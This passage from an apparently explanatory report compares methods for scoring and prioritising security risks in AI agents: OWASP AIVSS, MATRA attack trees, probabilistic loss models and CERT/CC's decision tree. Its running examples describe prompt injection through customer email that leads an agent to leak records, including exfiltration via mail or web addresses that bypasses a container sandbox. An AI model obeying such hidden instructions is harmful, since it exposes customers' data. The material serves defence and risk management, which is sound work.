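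Reading the scores by band reduces false precision but doesn't remove it, because a small change can still move a score across a boundary. Memory manipulation scores 8.9, just below critical, but would score 9.1 if an assessor raised any one of its three 0.5 ratings to 1. OWASP says users should act on a difference that crosses a boundary, such as 6.8 against 7.2, and ignore one that doesn't. The boundaries come from CVSS, where few scoring rules push mild flaws towards the top of the scale.

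### How mitigation changes the bands

The mitigation factor has a larger effect than most of the ten ratings. Strong controls limit the score to 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, so a flaw with strong controls cannot be rated high or critical. Partial controls limit it to 8.3, so a flaw with partial controls cannot be rated critical. Strong controls lower the score for tool misuse from 9.9 to 6.6, below unmitigated goal manipulation at 7.1.

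OWASP describes partial controls as incomplete, unreliable or not validated against realistic attacks. An assessor therefore needs only modest evidence to claim them, and the claim takes every flaw out of the critical band. If critical flaws block a release, engineers with a deadline will have a reason to claim partial controls. OWASP's default of 1.00 is a sensible safeguard because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a control works.

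OWASP sets the floor at 0.67, arguing that no control can anticipate everything an agent might do. It calls the number a provisional anchor, chosen by consensus and to be calibrated once organisations report how well their controls work. The argument supports having a floor, but not setting it at 0.67. A control that makes an attack impossible should lower the score by more than a third, and one that stops two-thirds of attacks should perhaps lower it by less if attackers can try to exploit the flaw thousands of times. In an agent with a factor sum of 6.5, strong controls also put every flaw between 4.2 and 6.7, so trivial and disastrous flaws are all rated medium.

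### What changed from version 0.5

Version 0.5 used an average:

AIVSS = (CVSS + factor sum) / 2 × threat multiplier

OWASP gave the technical flaw and the agent around it equal weight because it considered them equally important. Because the result is an average, it can be lower than the CVSS score, as it was in eight of the ten examples. The score for cascading failures stayed the same, and only the score for goal manipulation rose. A supply chain attack that took over the whole host went from 9.3 to 5.0 because the agent's capabilities had little to do with the attack. Version 0.8 treats the CVSS score as a floor before mitigation, so an agent can only make a flaw worse. That fits the idea of amplification better, but it crowds more scores near the top of the scale.

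In the earlier version, seven of the ten factor sums are higher than the totals of the ratings printed beside them. For example, tool misuse has a stated sum of 8.5, but its ratings add up to 7.0. With correct sums, orchestration and cascading failures would drop from high to medium. The document says its authors adjusted the sums "to align with the specified risk ranking", so the agreement between scores and ranking is not evidence for the formula. The sums in version 0.8 are correct.

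The old formula is still in use. *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), a study of a protocol that lets agents make payments, applied version 0.5 to a flaw that lets an agent reuse a valid payment mandate. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.9. Its AIVSS score was 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 once the multi-agent factor applied, both medium. With the same factor sums of 4.0 and 5.0, the version 0.8 formula gives 9.3 and 9.4, both critical. This comparison is approximate because one of the ten factors differs between the versions, but the gap is large enough that an AIVSS score is very hard to interpret without its version number.

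### Whether assessors agree

People who use CVSS often disagree about the same flaw. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 professional users, who rated several metrics inconsistently even for widespread flaws such as cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants a script in a web page. These metrics included the attacker's position, the need for user action, and scope. When 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again nine months later, 68 percent gave different severity ratings. The study covered an earlier version of CVSS. Version 4.0 has replaced scope but keeps the other two metrics.

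Nobody appears to have published a similar test of AIVSS. The formula would dampen disagreement about CVSS, since with a factor sum of 6.5 a one-point difference in the base score changes the result by only about 0.4. But it adds ten more ratings that assessors can disagree about. A second assessor of the support agent could defensibly rate tools, context, non-determinism and opacity as 1 instead of 0.5. For example, the agent edits a live database, and the rubric lists database access among the most powerful tools. These changes raise the factor sum from 5.0 to 7.0. The AIVSS score of a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 then rises by 0.1, while that of a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 rises from 5.9 to 7.5, from medium to high. AIVSS is therefore least reliable for mild flaws, whose scores it also changes most.

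Comparing OWASP's two versions is a rough substitute for testing whether scorers agree. Nine of the ten factors appear in both versions. Across the ten examples, 40 of the 90 ratings for those factors changed, 37 of them upwards. Revised scenarios and definitions explain some of the changes, but the supply chain scenario's factor sum rose from 1.0 to 6.5 even though the scenario is nearly the same in both versions. If the project's own experts can score one example so differently, two companies scoring similar agents should expect different results.

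### Scores for the support agent

Suppose the owners give T1, the leaked records, an illustrative CVSS score of 8.7. For T2 and T4 they use OWASP's scores for memory manipulation and untraceability. The 5.8 for T2 is probably too low, since OWASP assumes the attacker is an employee with high privileges, while the owners are concerned with a stranger who has an email account. They leave T3 out of the table because it has no attacker.

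| Threat | CVSS | AIVSS, factor sum 5.0 | AIVSS, factor sum 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: leaked records | 8.7, high | 9.3, critical | 9.6, critical |
| T2: planted memory | 5.8, medium | 7.8, high | 8.7, high |
| T4: untraceable actions | 5.3, medium | 7.6, high | 8.5, high |

Each threat moves up one band. T1 is still alone at the top, and T2 and T4 are still tied, so rating the ten factors has told the owners nothing new about what to fix first. The higher bands might persuade a manager that an agent deserves more caution than ordinary software. But they could also lead a company that compares all its systems by score to neglect a severe flaw in one of its other programs.

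AIVSS is more useful for choosing what kind of fix to make. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, as in goal manipulation, OWASP concludes that most of the risk comes from how the company has deployed the agent. It recommends narrowing the agent's autonomy, restricting its tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight, because patching the flaw alone would hardly lower the score. This advice is especially good for prompt injection, which may have no complete patch, because a company can still remove the tool that would let an injected instruction cause a leak.

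The size of the uplift is a crude guide to when that advice applies. With a factor sum of 6.5, the uplift exceeds the CVSS score for every flaw rated below about 3.9, including trivial ones that have nothing to do with autonomy. The individual factors and OWASP's table of which ones matter for each risk are better guides. For T2, the owners would start with persistence and ask whether the agent needs to remember customers for years or only for a few weeks. For T4, the table lists opacity, identity and non-determinism, and opacity directly concerns the logs. OWASP is also working on a companion method based on SSVC, which uses decision trees instead of a score.

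## Tracing paths to harm with attack trees and probabilities

A single likelihood rating for T1 covers at least two steps. The support agent must follow an instruction hidden in an email, and customer records must then leave the company by some route. An attack tree separates such steps in a diagram, with the harm at the top and the ways to cause it branching out below. A team can then rate each step separately and see which branches a control would block.

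### How MATRA builds and rates a tree

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, adapt NIST's 2012 guide to agents and add attack trees. Their method has four stages:

1. Draw a data flow diagram, which maps the system's processes, data stores and outside parties and the data that moves between them. It also marks trust boundaries, such as the point where a stranger's email enters the system. The team uses the diagram to list the assets that need protection.
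2. Rate impact by asset. For each asset, the system's owner judges how much a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would hurt the business: low, moderate or high. The team turns the results into impact scenarios, such as customer data leaking from the booking database.
3. Build a tree for each scenario. Below the scenario are the objectives, all of which an attacker must achieve. Below each objective are techniques, and below those are the specific routes that this system offers.
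4. Rate the likelihood of each route, combine the ratings, and look up the risk.

The likelihood of a route depends on whether the attacker has the skill it requires and on how likely it is to succeed against the existing controls. An accident requires no skill, so the assessor instead rates how likely it is to happen by itself. The ratings then combine as follows:

Likelihood of an objective = the highest likelihood among its routes

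Likelihood of a scenario = the lowest likelihood among its objectives

An attacker will take the easiest route to each objective but needs every objective, so the hardest one sets the limit. A small matrix turns the result into a risk score:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3, moderate | 6, high | 9, very high |
| Moderate | 2, low | 4, moderate | 6, high |
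| Low | 1, very low | 2, low | 3, moderate |

Picking the highest or lowest rating is valid on an ordinal scale, but the matrix multiplies ratings from 1 to 3, so a drop in score from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that the risk has fallen by two-thirds.

Other recent methods use similar trees with different ratings. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) takes the likelihood of a path from CVSS exploitability scores, and *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) multiplies likelihood and impact ratings for a healthcare system.

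### MATRA's results for OpenClaw

Van hamme and colleagues applied MATRA to a modelled deployment of OpenClaw, the open-source agent for which MITRE mapped attacks. In the model, a developer runs an online booking platform and lets the agent answer customer email, run commands and query the live database. This setting closely resembles the support agent's. The team identified nine impact scenarios and published risk scores for three, all of which have high impact.

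| Scenario | Controls | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaks (like T1) | Default settings | High | 9, very high |
| | Container sandboxing | High | 9, very high |
| | Restricted recipients and sanitised output | Low | 3, moderate |
| Faulty update corrupts bookings (like T3) | Default settings | Moderate | 6, high |
| | Read-only database role | Low | 3, moderate |
| Heavy queries take the platform down | Default settings | High | 9, very high |
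| | Limits on queries | Low | 3, moderate |

Container sandboxing runs the agent's commands in a sealed environment, in this case without network access, so those commands can't send data out. But the agent's messaging tool runs outside the container, so records can still leave by email or inside a web address in a chat reply. The risk drops only when the developer both restricts who can receive email and removes or rewrites web addresses that carry data. These controls limit what the agent can do after it follows a hidden instruction, but they don't make it less likely to follow one, because its job requires reading customer email.

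The faulty update can happen without an attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and the agent writes a command that cancels the paid ones too. A read-only database role makes this impossible. Sandboxing doesn't help, because the agent still needs to reach the database.

The support agent's owners couldn't copy these controls unchanged. Their agent has to edit bookings, so a read-only role would stop it from working. They could instead have a person confirm each change before it takes effect, which the paper also suggests. Restricting recipients wouldn't be enough either, because the attacker in this scenario is a customer and the agent must be able to reply to customers. The owners would also need to check that each reply contains only the recipient's own records.

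All of these scores come from expert ratings, and nobody measured how often the attacks or errors occur. Two of the ratings are debatable. The faulty update has a high impact rating because a deliberate attack on the database would be that serious, but the paper's impact table rates accidental damage to the database as moderate. With that rating, the read-only role would lower the risk from 4 to 2. For the data leak, the lookup tables assign a moderate likelihood to a route that requires little skill, even if controls usually stop it. The score therefore drops to 3 only if getting the records out takes more than basic skill, and otherwise drops to 6.

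T4 resembles none of the nine scenarios, since MATRA, like other security methods, looks only for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

### Replacing the ratings with probabilities

Suppose an attack has two objectives, each with a probability of 0.5. The lowest likelihood is 0.5, so MATRA's rule would give the whole attack 0.5. If the objectives are independent, the probability of achieving both is much lower:

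P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Now suppose an objective has five independent channels, each with a probability of 0.2. The highest likelihood is 0.2, but by the formula for repeated attempts, an attacker who can try all five is much more likely to succeed:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 0.67

With independent steps, the rule therefore overstates the chance of achieving several objectives and understates the chance of finding an open route. These errors can partly cancel. If an attack needs one objective with probability 0.5 and another that can be reached through any of these five channels, the rule gives 0.2, but the true probability is 0.34. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, and they advise teams to look at all feasible routes, not just the easiest.

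Whether the highest likelihood is the right choice depends on how many routes the attacker can try. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, label the branches of their models accordingly:

| Branch | What the attacker needs | Probability for independent steps *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Both steps | *a* × *b* |
| OR | Either step, and can try both | *a* + *b* − *a* × *b* |
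| CHOICE | Either step, but can try only one | That of the step the attacker picks |

MATRA's rule fits a CHOICE branch if the attacker knows which route is best. But an attacker who can email the support agent every day has more than one try, so an OR branch is usually a closer fit.

Probabilities also capture the benefit of controls that block only some routes. If an attacker has five independent channels, each with a 0.2 chance of success, closing one lowers the chance of at least one success from 0.67 to 0.59, but the highest likelihood stays at 0.2. Sandboxing therefore appears to achieve nothing in the OpenClaw leak when only the highest likelihood is counted, even though it closes some of the routes.

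For T1, the owners' red team found that 1 percent of injected emails cause a leak. Suppose the agent follows the hidden instructions in 5 percent of these emails, and 20 percent of those cases leak records. If checks on recipients and content cut the second rate from 20 to 2 percent, the share of injected emails that cause a leak drops to 0.1 percent. With 100 injected emails a year, the yearly chance of at least one leak falls from 63 to 10 percent.

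### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying the separate probabilities works only if the steps are independent. The general formula uses the probability of one step given that another has succeeded:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose half of all model versions are weak and half are strong. An attacker has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each of two steps against a weak version and a 0.1 chance at each against a strong one. Averaged over all versions, each step has a 0.5 chance of success, as before. But the chance of completing both is half of 0.9 × 0.9 plus half of 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.41. Treating the steps as independent and multiplying their averages would give 0.25.

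In the extreme case, a single hidden weakness determines every step. The chance of completing both steps can then be as high as the chance of completing the less likely one, and the chance of finding an open channel can be as low as the chance for the channel most likely to be open. MATRA's rule gives these values, so it would be exactly right for a system in which everything fails together.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop with 22 experts and add their own analysis. They find that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent and rarely justify the assumption. An AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at evading detection. Accounting for every such link takes a lot of work because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten.

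An easier approach is to identify the one or two causes that most steps share, such as the model version or a faulty filter, and calculate the tree separately for each case. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the probability of each step given that the previous step succeeded.

### Ranges and Monte Carlo simulation

The inputs to a tree are uncertain, and replacing an uncertain rate with its average can give the wrong answer. Suppose the owners think that either 0.1 or 1.9 percent of injected emails cause a leak, and consider the two equally likely. The average rate is 1 percent, which would mean a 63 percent chance of at least one leak in 100 emails. But the chance is 10 percent at the lower rate and 85 percent at the higher one, which average to 47 percent. The average is lower because the chance of a leak rises more slowly as the rate grows, so raising the rate from 1 to 1.9 percent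 increases the chance less than lowering it to 0.1 percent reduces it.

When many inputs are uncertain, simulating is easier than working through every case. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each input from its range, works out what happens, and repeats this thousands of times. For T1, each run could draw a success rate and a number of injected emails, randomly determine whether a leak occurs, and draw a cost if it does. The share of runs with a leak estimates the yearly probability, and the average cost over all runs estimates the expected loss.

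More runs reduce random error, but they can't correct a bad range. Rare outcomes need many runs. An event with a probability of 0.5 percent happens about 25 times in 5,000 runs, and chance alone could make that 15 or 35.

The shape of a range matters too. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its average is:

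μ = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

If a leak could cost between £10,000 and £1 million and most likely costs £50,000, the average cost is about £202,000. A team that entered only the most likely cost would understate the average by a factor of four. Most of the average comes from the £1 million, which is probably the estimate the team is least sure of.

### Expected loss and intolerable loss

With probabilities and costs, the owners can rank threats by expected loss. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, splits it into three factors, which it credits to earlier work by Srivastava and Sah:

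Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity of the harm

Each factor needs its own evidence. For T3, the owners can measure the failure rate with a test on a copy of the database, use a trial of the approval step to estimate how many faulty updates staff would catch, and estimate the cost from past repairs. At one bulk update a week and a measured failure rate of 0.4 percent, they can expect about 0.21 faulty updates a year. Suppose staff catch half of them, and the rest cost £80,000 each on average and never more than £200,000.

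For T1, suppose the new checks on email are in place, so that 100 injected emails cause 0.1 leaks a year on average. Suppose also that 95 percent of leaks expose a few records and cost £20,000, while 5 percent expose the whole database and cost £1 million. The company could not survive losing £500,000 in one event.

| Threat | Harmful events a year | Average cost | Expected yearly loss | Yearly chance of a loss above £500,000 |
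|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: leaked records | 0.10 | £69,000 | £6,900 | 0.5% |
| T3: faulty bulk update | 0.10 | £80,000 | £8,300 | 0% |

T3 ranks first by expected loss, but T1 ranks first by the chance of an intolerable loss. Expected loss suits a company that can absorb its bad years, because good and bad years balance out over time. A company that one bad year could bankrupt has good reason to look at the last column first, because it would have no later years to make up the loss. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar measure for regulators, the probability that an AI system causes more than a set amount of harm within a set time.

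Some measures of bad outcomes can leave out the worst ones. The 95th percentile is the loss that 95 percent of years do not exceed. For T1 it is only £20,000, because the £1 million leak happens in far fewer than 5 percent of years. The average loss in the worst 5 percent of years, called CVaR95 (conditional value at risk), is about £120,000. This average includes the large leak along with many small ones.

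The ranking depends heavily on the largest plausible loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, suggests that red teaming can bound this loss by finding the most sensitive data an agent can be made to leak. But the worst leak testers find shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. The agent's permissions set a firmer upper limit. If it can retrieve only ten customer records a day, a single leak is unlikely to expose every customer's record.

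Both measures also need a common unit, usually money. *R-BED* doesn't claim that non-financial harms can be priced. The owners can estimate what an unexplained booking change costs in refunds, but that sum would leave out most of T4's damage to accountability, which they rated as severe.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers have long made calculations of this kind. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely a complex system is to fail and how bad the consequences would be, by analysing the sequences of events that lead to harm. Its two main diagrams are the fault tree and the event tree, which according to Jackson and colleagues were first used on a large scale in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as damage to a reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. An event tree starts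 with an initial problem, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards through the success or failure of each safety system.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why tracing paths to harm and estimating their probabilities is harder for AI. An engineer can estimate a power grid's risk of failure by combining the known failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network has no comparable parts and may fail in ways nobody anticipated.

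Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask for bands instead of exact probabilities, each covering, for example, a tenfold range. Assessors trace how a system's capabilities could lead to harm, choose a band for likelihood and one for severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. The method covers harm to society as a whole, so it would need narrowing for one booking agent. But wide bands suit a threat such as T2. The owners have no test results for it, so they could defend "between 1 and 10 percent a year" more easily than 4 percent.

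### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, many of them at the AI risk-management organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Their question was how much AI helps the attackers. Each model multiplies four factors:

Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

The researchers broke the probability of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics. They first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular benchmark tasks. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited answered for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. In a two-round Delphi survey, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that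 range. Because each expert had to provide 50 such estimates, the researchers used a language model playing five experts for all nine scenarios.

With AI as capable as in October 2025, expected damage in the models was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The two decreases, for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, may not be real. The simulated experts' responses included the explanation that current AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline. Cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average, even if the most likely value stays the same.

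In the ransomware scenario for small companies, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These errors multiply when the estimates are combined, so two estimates that are each 70 percent lower make the product about 11 times smaller. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were much larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

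Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. Their models also concern people who use AI to carry out attacks, while the support agent's owners need to know how often attacks on an agent succeed. The owners could still use the method of asking for ranges and reasons one step at a time.

### Models of agents

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, apply a formula and a simulation to two agents: a warehouse robot and a bank's agent for processing loan documents. They multiply ratings for how often a threat occurs, how reachable and exploitable the system is, how severe the outcome is and how far the damage spreads. They then divide by the effectiveness of the controls, *K*:

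*K* = P(catastrophe without controls) / P(catastrophe with controls)

To calculate *K*, they use a Markov model, in which a system moves at set rates between states such as safe, compromised, contained and catastrophic. For the bank's agent, *K* is 1.339 and the chance of catastrophe is 22 percent with controls, which implies about 30 percent without them. For the robot, the controls lower the chance from about 77 percent to 51 percent.

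In 5,000 simulated runs for each agent, the robot had both a higher average risk score (2.6 million against 1.0 million) and a higher 95th percentile (6.8 million against 2.3 million). The scores don't represent money, and the model treats the factors it multiplies as independent. Karim and colleagues leave it to future work to replace expert-assigned values with measurements.

The time window is a bigger problem for the bank's agent. Both simulations cover only 0.75 seconds, which is reasonable for a robot about to hit someone but not for processing loans. The score penalizes time spent in a damaged state that nobody can observe, which would be relevant to T4. This penalty is negligible over 0.75 seconds, but it became the largest part of the score in 12-hour hospital scenarios. The choice of window could therefore determine whether T4 ranks first or last.

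In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) estimate the loss an insurer would have to cover for each agent run. They base the estimate on the agent's recorded actions, the customer's assets and the terms of the contract. On 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents, controls that responded to these records cut CVaR95, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, by 72 percent.

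The runs were real, but written rules assigned the cost of each one. Experts accepted 295 of 300 of these cost labels in an audit, so the rules seem reasonable to specialists, but nobody compared the labels with paid claims for the same runs. In a separate check of 5,000 runs, the researchers' risk score ranked a more dangerous run above a safer one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A 72 percent reduction in modelled losses is therefore weak evidence of what the controls would save a company.

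### Do the numbers give false precision?

T1's 0.5 percent chance of an intolerable loss rests on a guess that one leak in 20 exposes the whole database. If the true share is one in five, the chance rises to 2 percent, T1's expected loss rises to £21,600, and T1 then ranks first on both measures. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that adding detail helps when data are poor, because it can make a result look more accurate while leaving it sensitive to weak assumptions.

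*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that probability distributions prevent the false precision of single estimates. It uses them in a Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the probability of each event depends on others. But distributions help only if they are wide enough, and the simulated experts in SaferAI's study often gave ranges too narrow to match the baseline.

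A better reply is that giving numbers makes assumptions visible. Murray and colleagues publish theirs so that other experts can find where they disagree. Likewise, anyone who doubts T1's figure can look at the "one in 20" and check how many records the agent can retrieve at once. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) adds that early AI risk models have little choice but to rely on experts, as the US nuclear regulator does for some of its estimates.

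Probabilities can also be scored against what happens. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10 percent scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. The owners expect 8 percent of the 30 disputed changes each year to be untraceable, which is two or three. If ten turn out to be untraceable, they will know within a year that the estimate was too low.

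Forecasts of rare events are much harder to score. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a major leak at 1 percent and another puts it at 5 percent, ten years without a leak would do little to show which is right. The chance of a leak-free decade is 90 percent under the first forecast and 60 percent under the second. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate models of AI catastrophes against outcomes that haven't occurred, and they suggest validating parts of a model instead. For T1, the owners can regularly measure how many injected emails arrive, how many the agent follows and how many outgoing messages the new checks block.

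Exact totals may matter less than whether the ranking holds. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still show the same control helping most. If T1 stays above T3 across every range the owners consider plausible, they can act on that ranking without trusting either total. If the ranking changes, as it does here when expected loss is used, they know which guess to investigate first.

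Estimating each step's probability well does not show whether the attack tree is missing a branch. If the OpenClaw assessors had listed only the routes that use the agent's commands, sandboxing would have seemed to stop the leak, even with careful estimates.

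## Deciding where mitigation effort goes

Companies that choose controls by working down a ranked list of threats can waste money, because a threat's rank doesn't reflect what a control costs, how well it works or how many threats it addresses.

### A budget of 10

Suppose the support agent's owners have 10 units to spend this year and three controls to choose from. The figures are illustrative and separate from the earlier estimates in pounds.

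| Control | Cost | Threats treated | Cut in expected yearly loss | Cut per unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict outbound mail | 10 | T1 | 50 | 5 |
| Confirm bulk edits | 5 | T3 | 30 | 6 |
| Better logging and memory checks | 5 | T2 and T4 | 30 together | 6 |

If T1 tops the list, the owners restrict outbound mail first. That uses the whole budget of 10 units and cuts expected loss by 50. Confirming bulk edits and improving the logging and memory checks would use the same budget and cut expected loss by 60.

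A ranking with T4 at the top leads to the better set, but only because of the prices. The owners would buy the logging and memory checks, find they could no longer afford the mail restriction, and move on to bulk edits.

Working through threats one at a time also undervalues a control that treats several. Suppose the logging and memory checks cut the expected losses from T2 and T4 by 15 each. Someone considering only T4 would count a cut of 3 per unit spent, the worst value in the table, although the cut across both threats is 6 per unit.

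Choosing controls by their cut per unit is better than following the ranking, but it can still miss the best combination. Suppose a fourth control needed 6 units and cut expected loss by 42, or 7 per unit. The owners would choose it first and have 4 units left, too few for any other control. Expected loss would then fall by 42 instead of 60.

### Stating the problem formally

Let *S* be a set of controls, *c*ᵢ the cost of control *i*, *B* the budget, and *L*(*S*) the expected loss with those controls in place. The owners want to:

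Choose *S* to minimise *L*(*S*), subject to Σ *c*ᵢ ≤ *B*, summed over the controls in *S*

When the cuts add up, mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. Three controls give eight possible sets, so the owners can check them all by hand. Twenty give about a million, which a computer can check in seconds.

The cuts from separate mitigations often can't be added together, so the formula uses the loss for the whole set. Suppose T1 has an expected loss of 100, a mail filter removes 40 percent of injected emails, and a mail restriction stops half of the leaks that the remaining emails would cause. The filter reduces the loss to 60 and the restriction halves that to 30. Together they cut the loss by 70, less than the 90 their separate cuts of 40 and 50 would total. Similarly, good logs are worth less for repairing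 faulty bulk updates once staff catch most of those updates in advance.

The best set of controls also changes with the budget. With 15 units, the owners should restrict outbound mail and buy one of the cheaper controls, which cuts the loss by 80. With 20, they can buy all three and cut it by 110. If a unit of cost and a unit of loss are the same amount of money, every control saves at least five times its price in the first year, and the owners should ask for a bigger budget.

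All of this depends on the estimated cuts. Restricting outbound mail becomes the best use of 10 units if it would cut T1's expected loss by more than 60. That is only a fifth more than the estimate, and estimates for agents are rarely that accurate. Before they spend the money, the owners should therefore work out how large an error would change their choice and check whether the estimate could be off by that much.

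### Adding a limit for intolerable risks

Minimising expected loss can leave a company exposed to an event it could not survive. The owners can rule this out by adding a limit for each intolerable outcome *k*:

*P*ₖ(*S*) ≤ *t*ₖ

Here *P*ₖ(*S*) is the yearly probability of the outcome with the controls in place, and *t*ₖ is the highest probability the company will tolerate.

The earlier estimates for T1 imply about a 5 percent yearly chance of a loss the company could not survive, or 0.5 percent with checks on outgoing mail. If the restriction on outbound mail works equally well and the owners limit that chance to 1 percent, every permitted set of mitigations must include the restriction. With a budget of 10, they can then choose only the mail restriction, which reverses the earlier choice. They give up 10 units of expected savings to make such a loss much less likely.

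Limits can also conflict with the budget. If the law required the company to explain every disputed booking change, the owners would need better logging as well, and the two controls together cost 15. No set of controls within the budget would then meet both limits. The owners would have to find more money, give the agent a smaller job or switch it off.

Giving the agent a smaller job often takes the least effort of these. Suppose the owners could spend 5 units to restrict the agent to the record of the customer it is answering, and that this cut T1's expected loss by 35. Combined with confirmed bulk edits, the restriction would take 10 units and cut expected loss by 65, more than any set of the original controls could for the same effort. It would also meet the limit on ruinous leaks, because no single leak could expose the whole database. The database itself would have to enforce the rule,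 and the company would need to verify who each customer is, since a sender's address is easy to forge. OWASP likewise advises companies to constrain an agent when most of its AIVSS score comes from autonomy, and the controls that worked in MATRA's model of OpenClaw also restricted what the agent could do.

### CERT/CC's decision tree

A decision tree can set priorities without a score. In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an assessor answers a few questions about a flaw and uses the answers to look up how urgently to act. The method comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is an SSVC tree for AI agents. It shares its name with OWASP's scoring system but doesn't use OWASP's formula. The draft is unfinished, but its decision table is complete.

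The tree has three decision points:

- Exploitation: there is no sign of it, there is a public proof of concept or a well-known method, or real attackers are actively using the flaw.
- Agentic impact level: the agent is a copilot under close human oversight, a specialist with significant autonomy in one domain, or a prime mover that can direct other systems and change its own logic.
- Systemic impact: the harm would be contained, significant (for example, moderate financial loss or disruption to a major business function) or critical (a threat to the organisation's survival, public safety or critical infrastructure).

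| Exploitation | Agent | Contained | Significant | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Copilot | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None | Specialist | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None | Prime mover | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Public method | Copilot | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public method | Specialist | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
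| Public method | Prime mover | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Active | Copilot | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Active | Specialist | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |
| Active | Prime mover | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

"Scheduled" means fixing the flaw during regular maintenance, and "out-of-cycle" means fixing it sooner. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains that "immediate" calls for all available resources and may mean pausing normal operations. "Defer" means not acting for now, though many organisations will want to fix such flaws eventually, perhaps within 90 days.

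T1 relies on hiding instructions in an email, which is a well-known method, so exploitation is at least "public method". The support agent is a specialist, and leaked customer records would do significant harm, so the outcome is out-of-cycle. The harm is arguably critical, because CERT/CC's definition of critical harm includes a widespread data breach, but the outcome would be the same. Credible reports that real attackers were exploiting the flaw would change the outcome to immediate.

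CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends deriving the agent's level from three further ratings: how much it can do by itself, how far it adapts to its surroundings, and how well people can predict and verify its behaviour. The support agent acts with minimal supervision, remembers customers between sessions and is only partly traceable, which makes it a specialist. If its logs were too incomplete for anyone to audit its actions, it would count as a prime mover, even though it directs no other systems. A leak with critical impact would then need immediate rather than out-of-cycle action, so the gaps behind T4 can raise the priority of T1.

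The tree avoids arithmetic on ordinal ratings, and anyone can trace how it reached an outcome. But it separates flaws less well than four outcomes might suggest, because only one of the 27 paths leads to "defer", while 19 lead to "out-of-cycle" or "immediate". CERT/CC also intends the agent's level to describe the whole system, so only exploitation and systemic impact distinguish one flaw in the support agent from another. T3 has no attacker, so the exploitation question doesn't fit it.

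The tree also leaves out costs and controls, so it can set a deadline for T1 but can't show whether to restrict outbound mail or narrow the agent's access to records. If it rates ten flaws as immediate, the owners still have to choose controls within a budget.

CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes a decision tree that the US cybersecurity agency uses for software flaws in general. Its five inputs are exploitation, technical impact, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much essential work depends on the affected system, and the effect on public well-being. None of them directly measures an agent's autonomy, the main addition in CERT/CC's draft.

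### Rating the whole agent

Other methods rate an agent as a whole to decide how much oversight it needs. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

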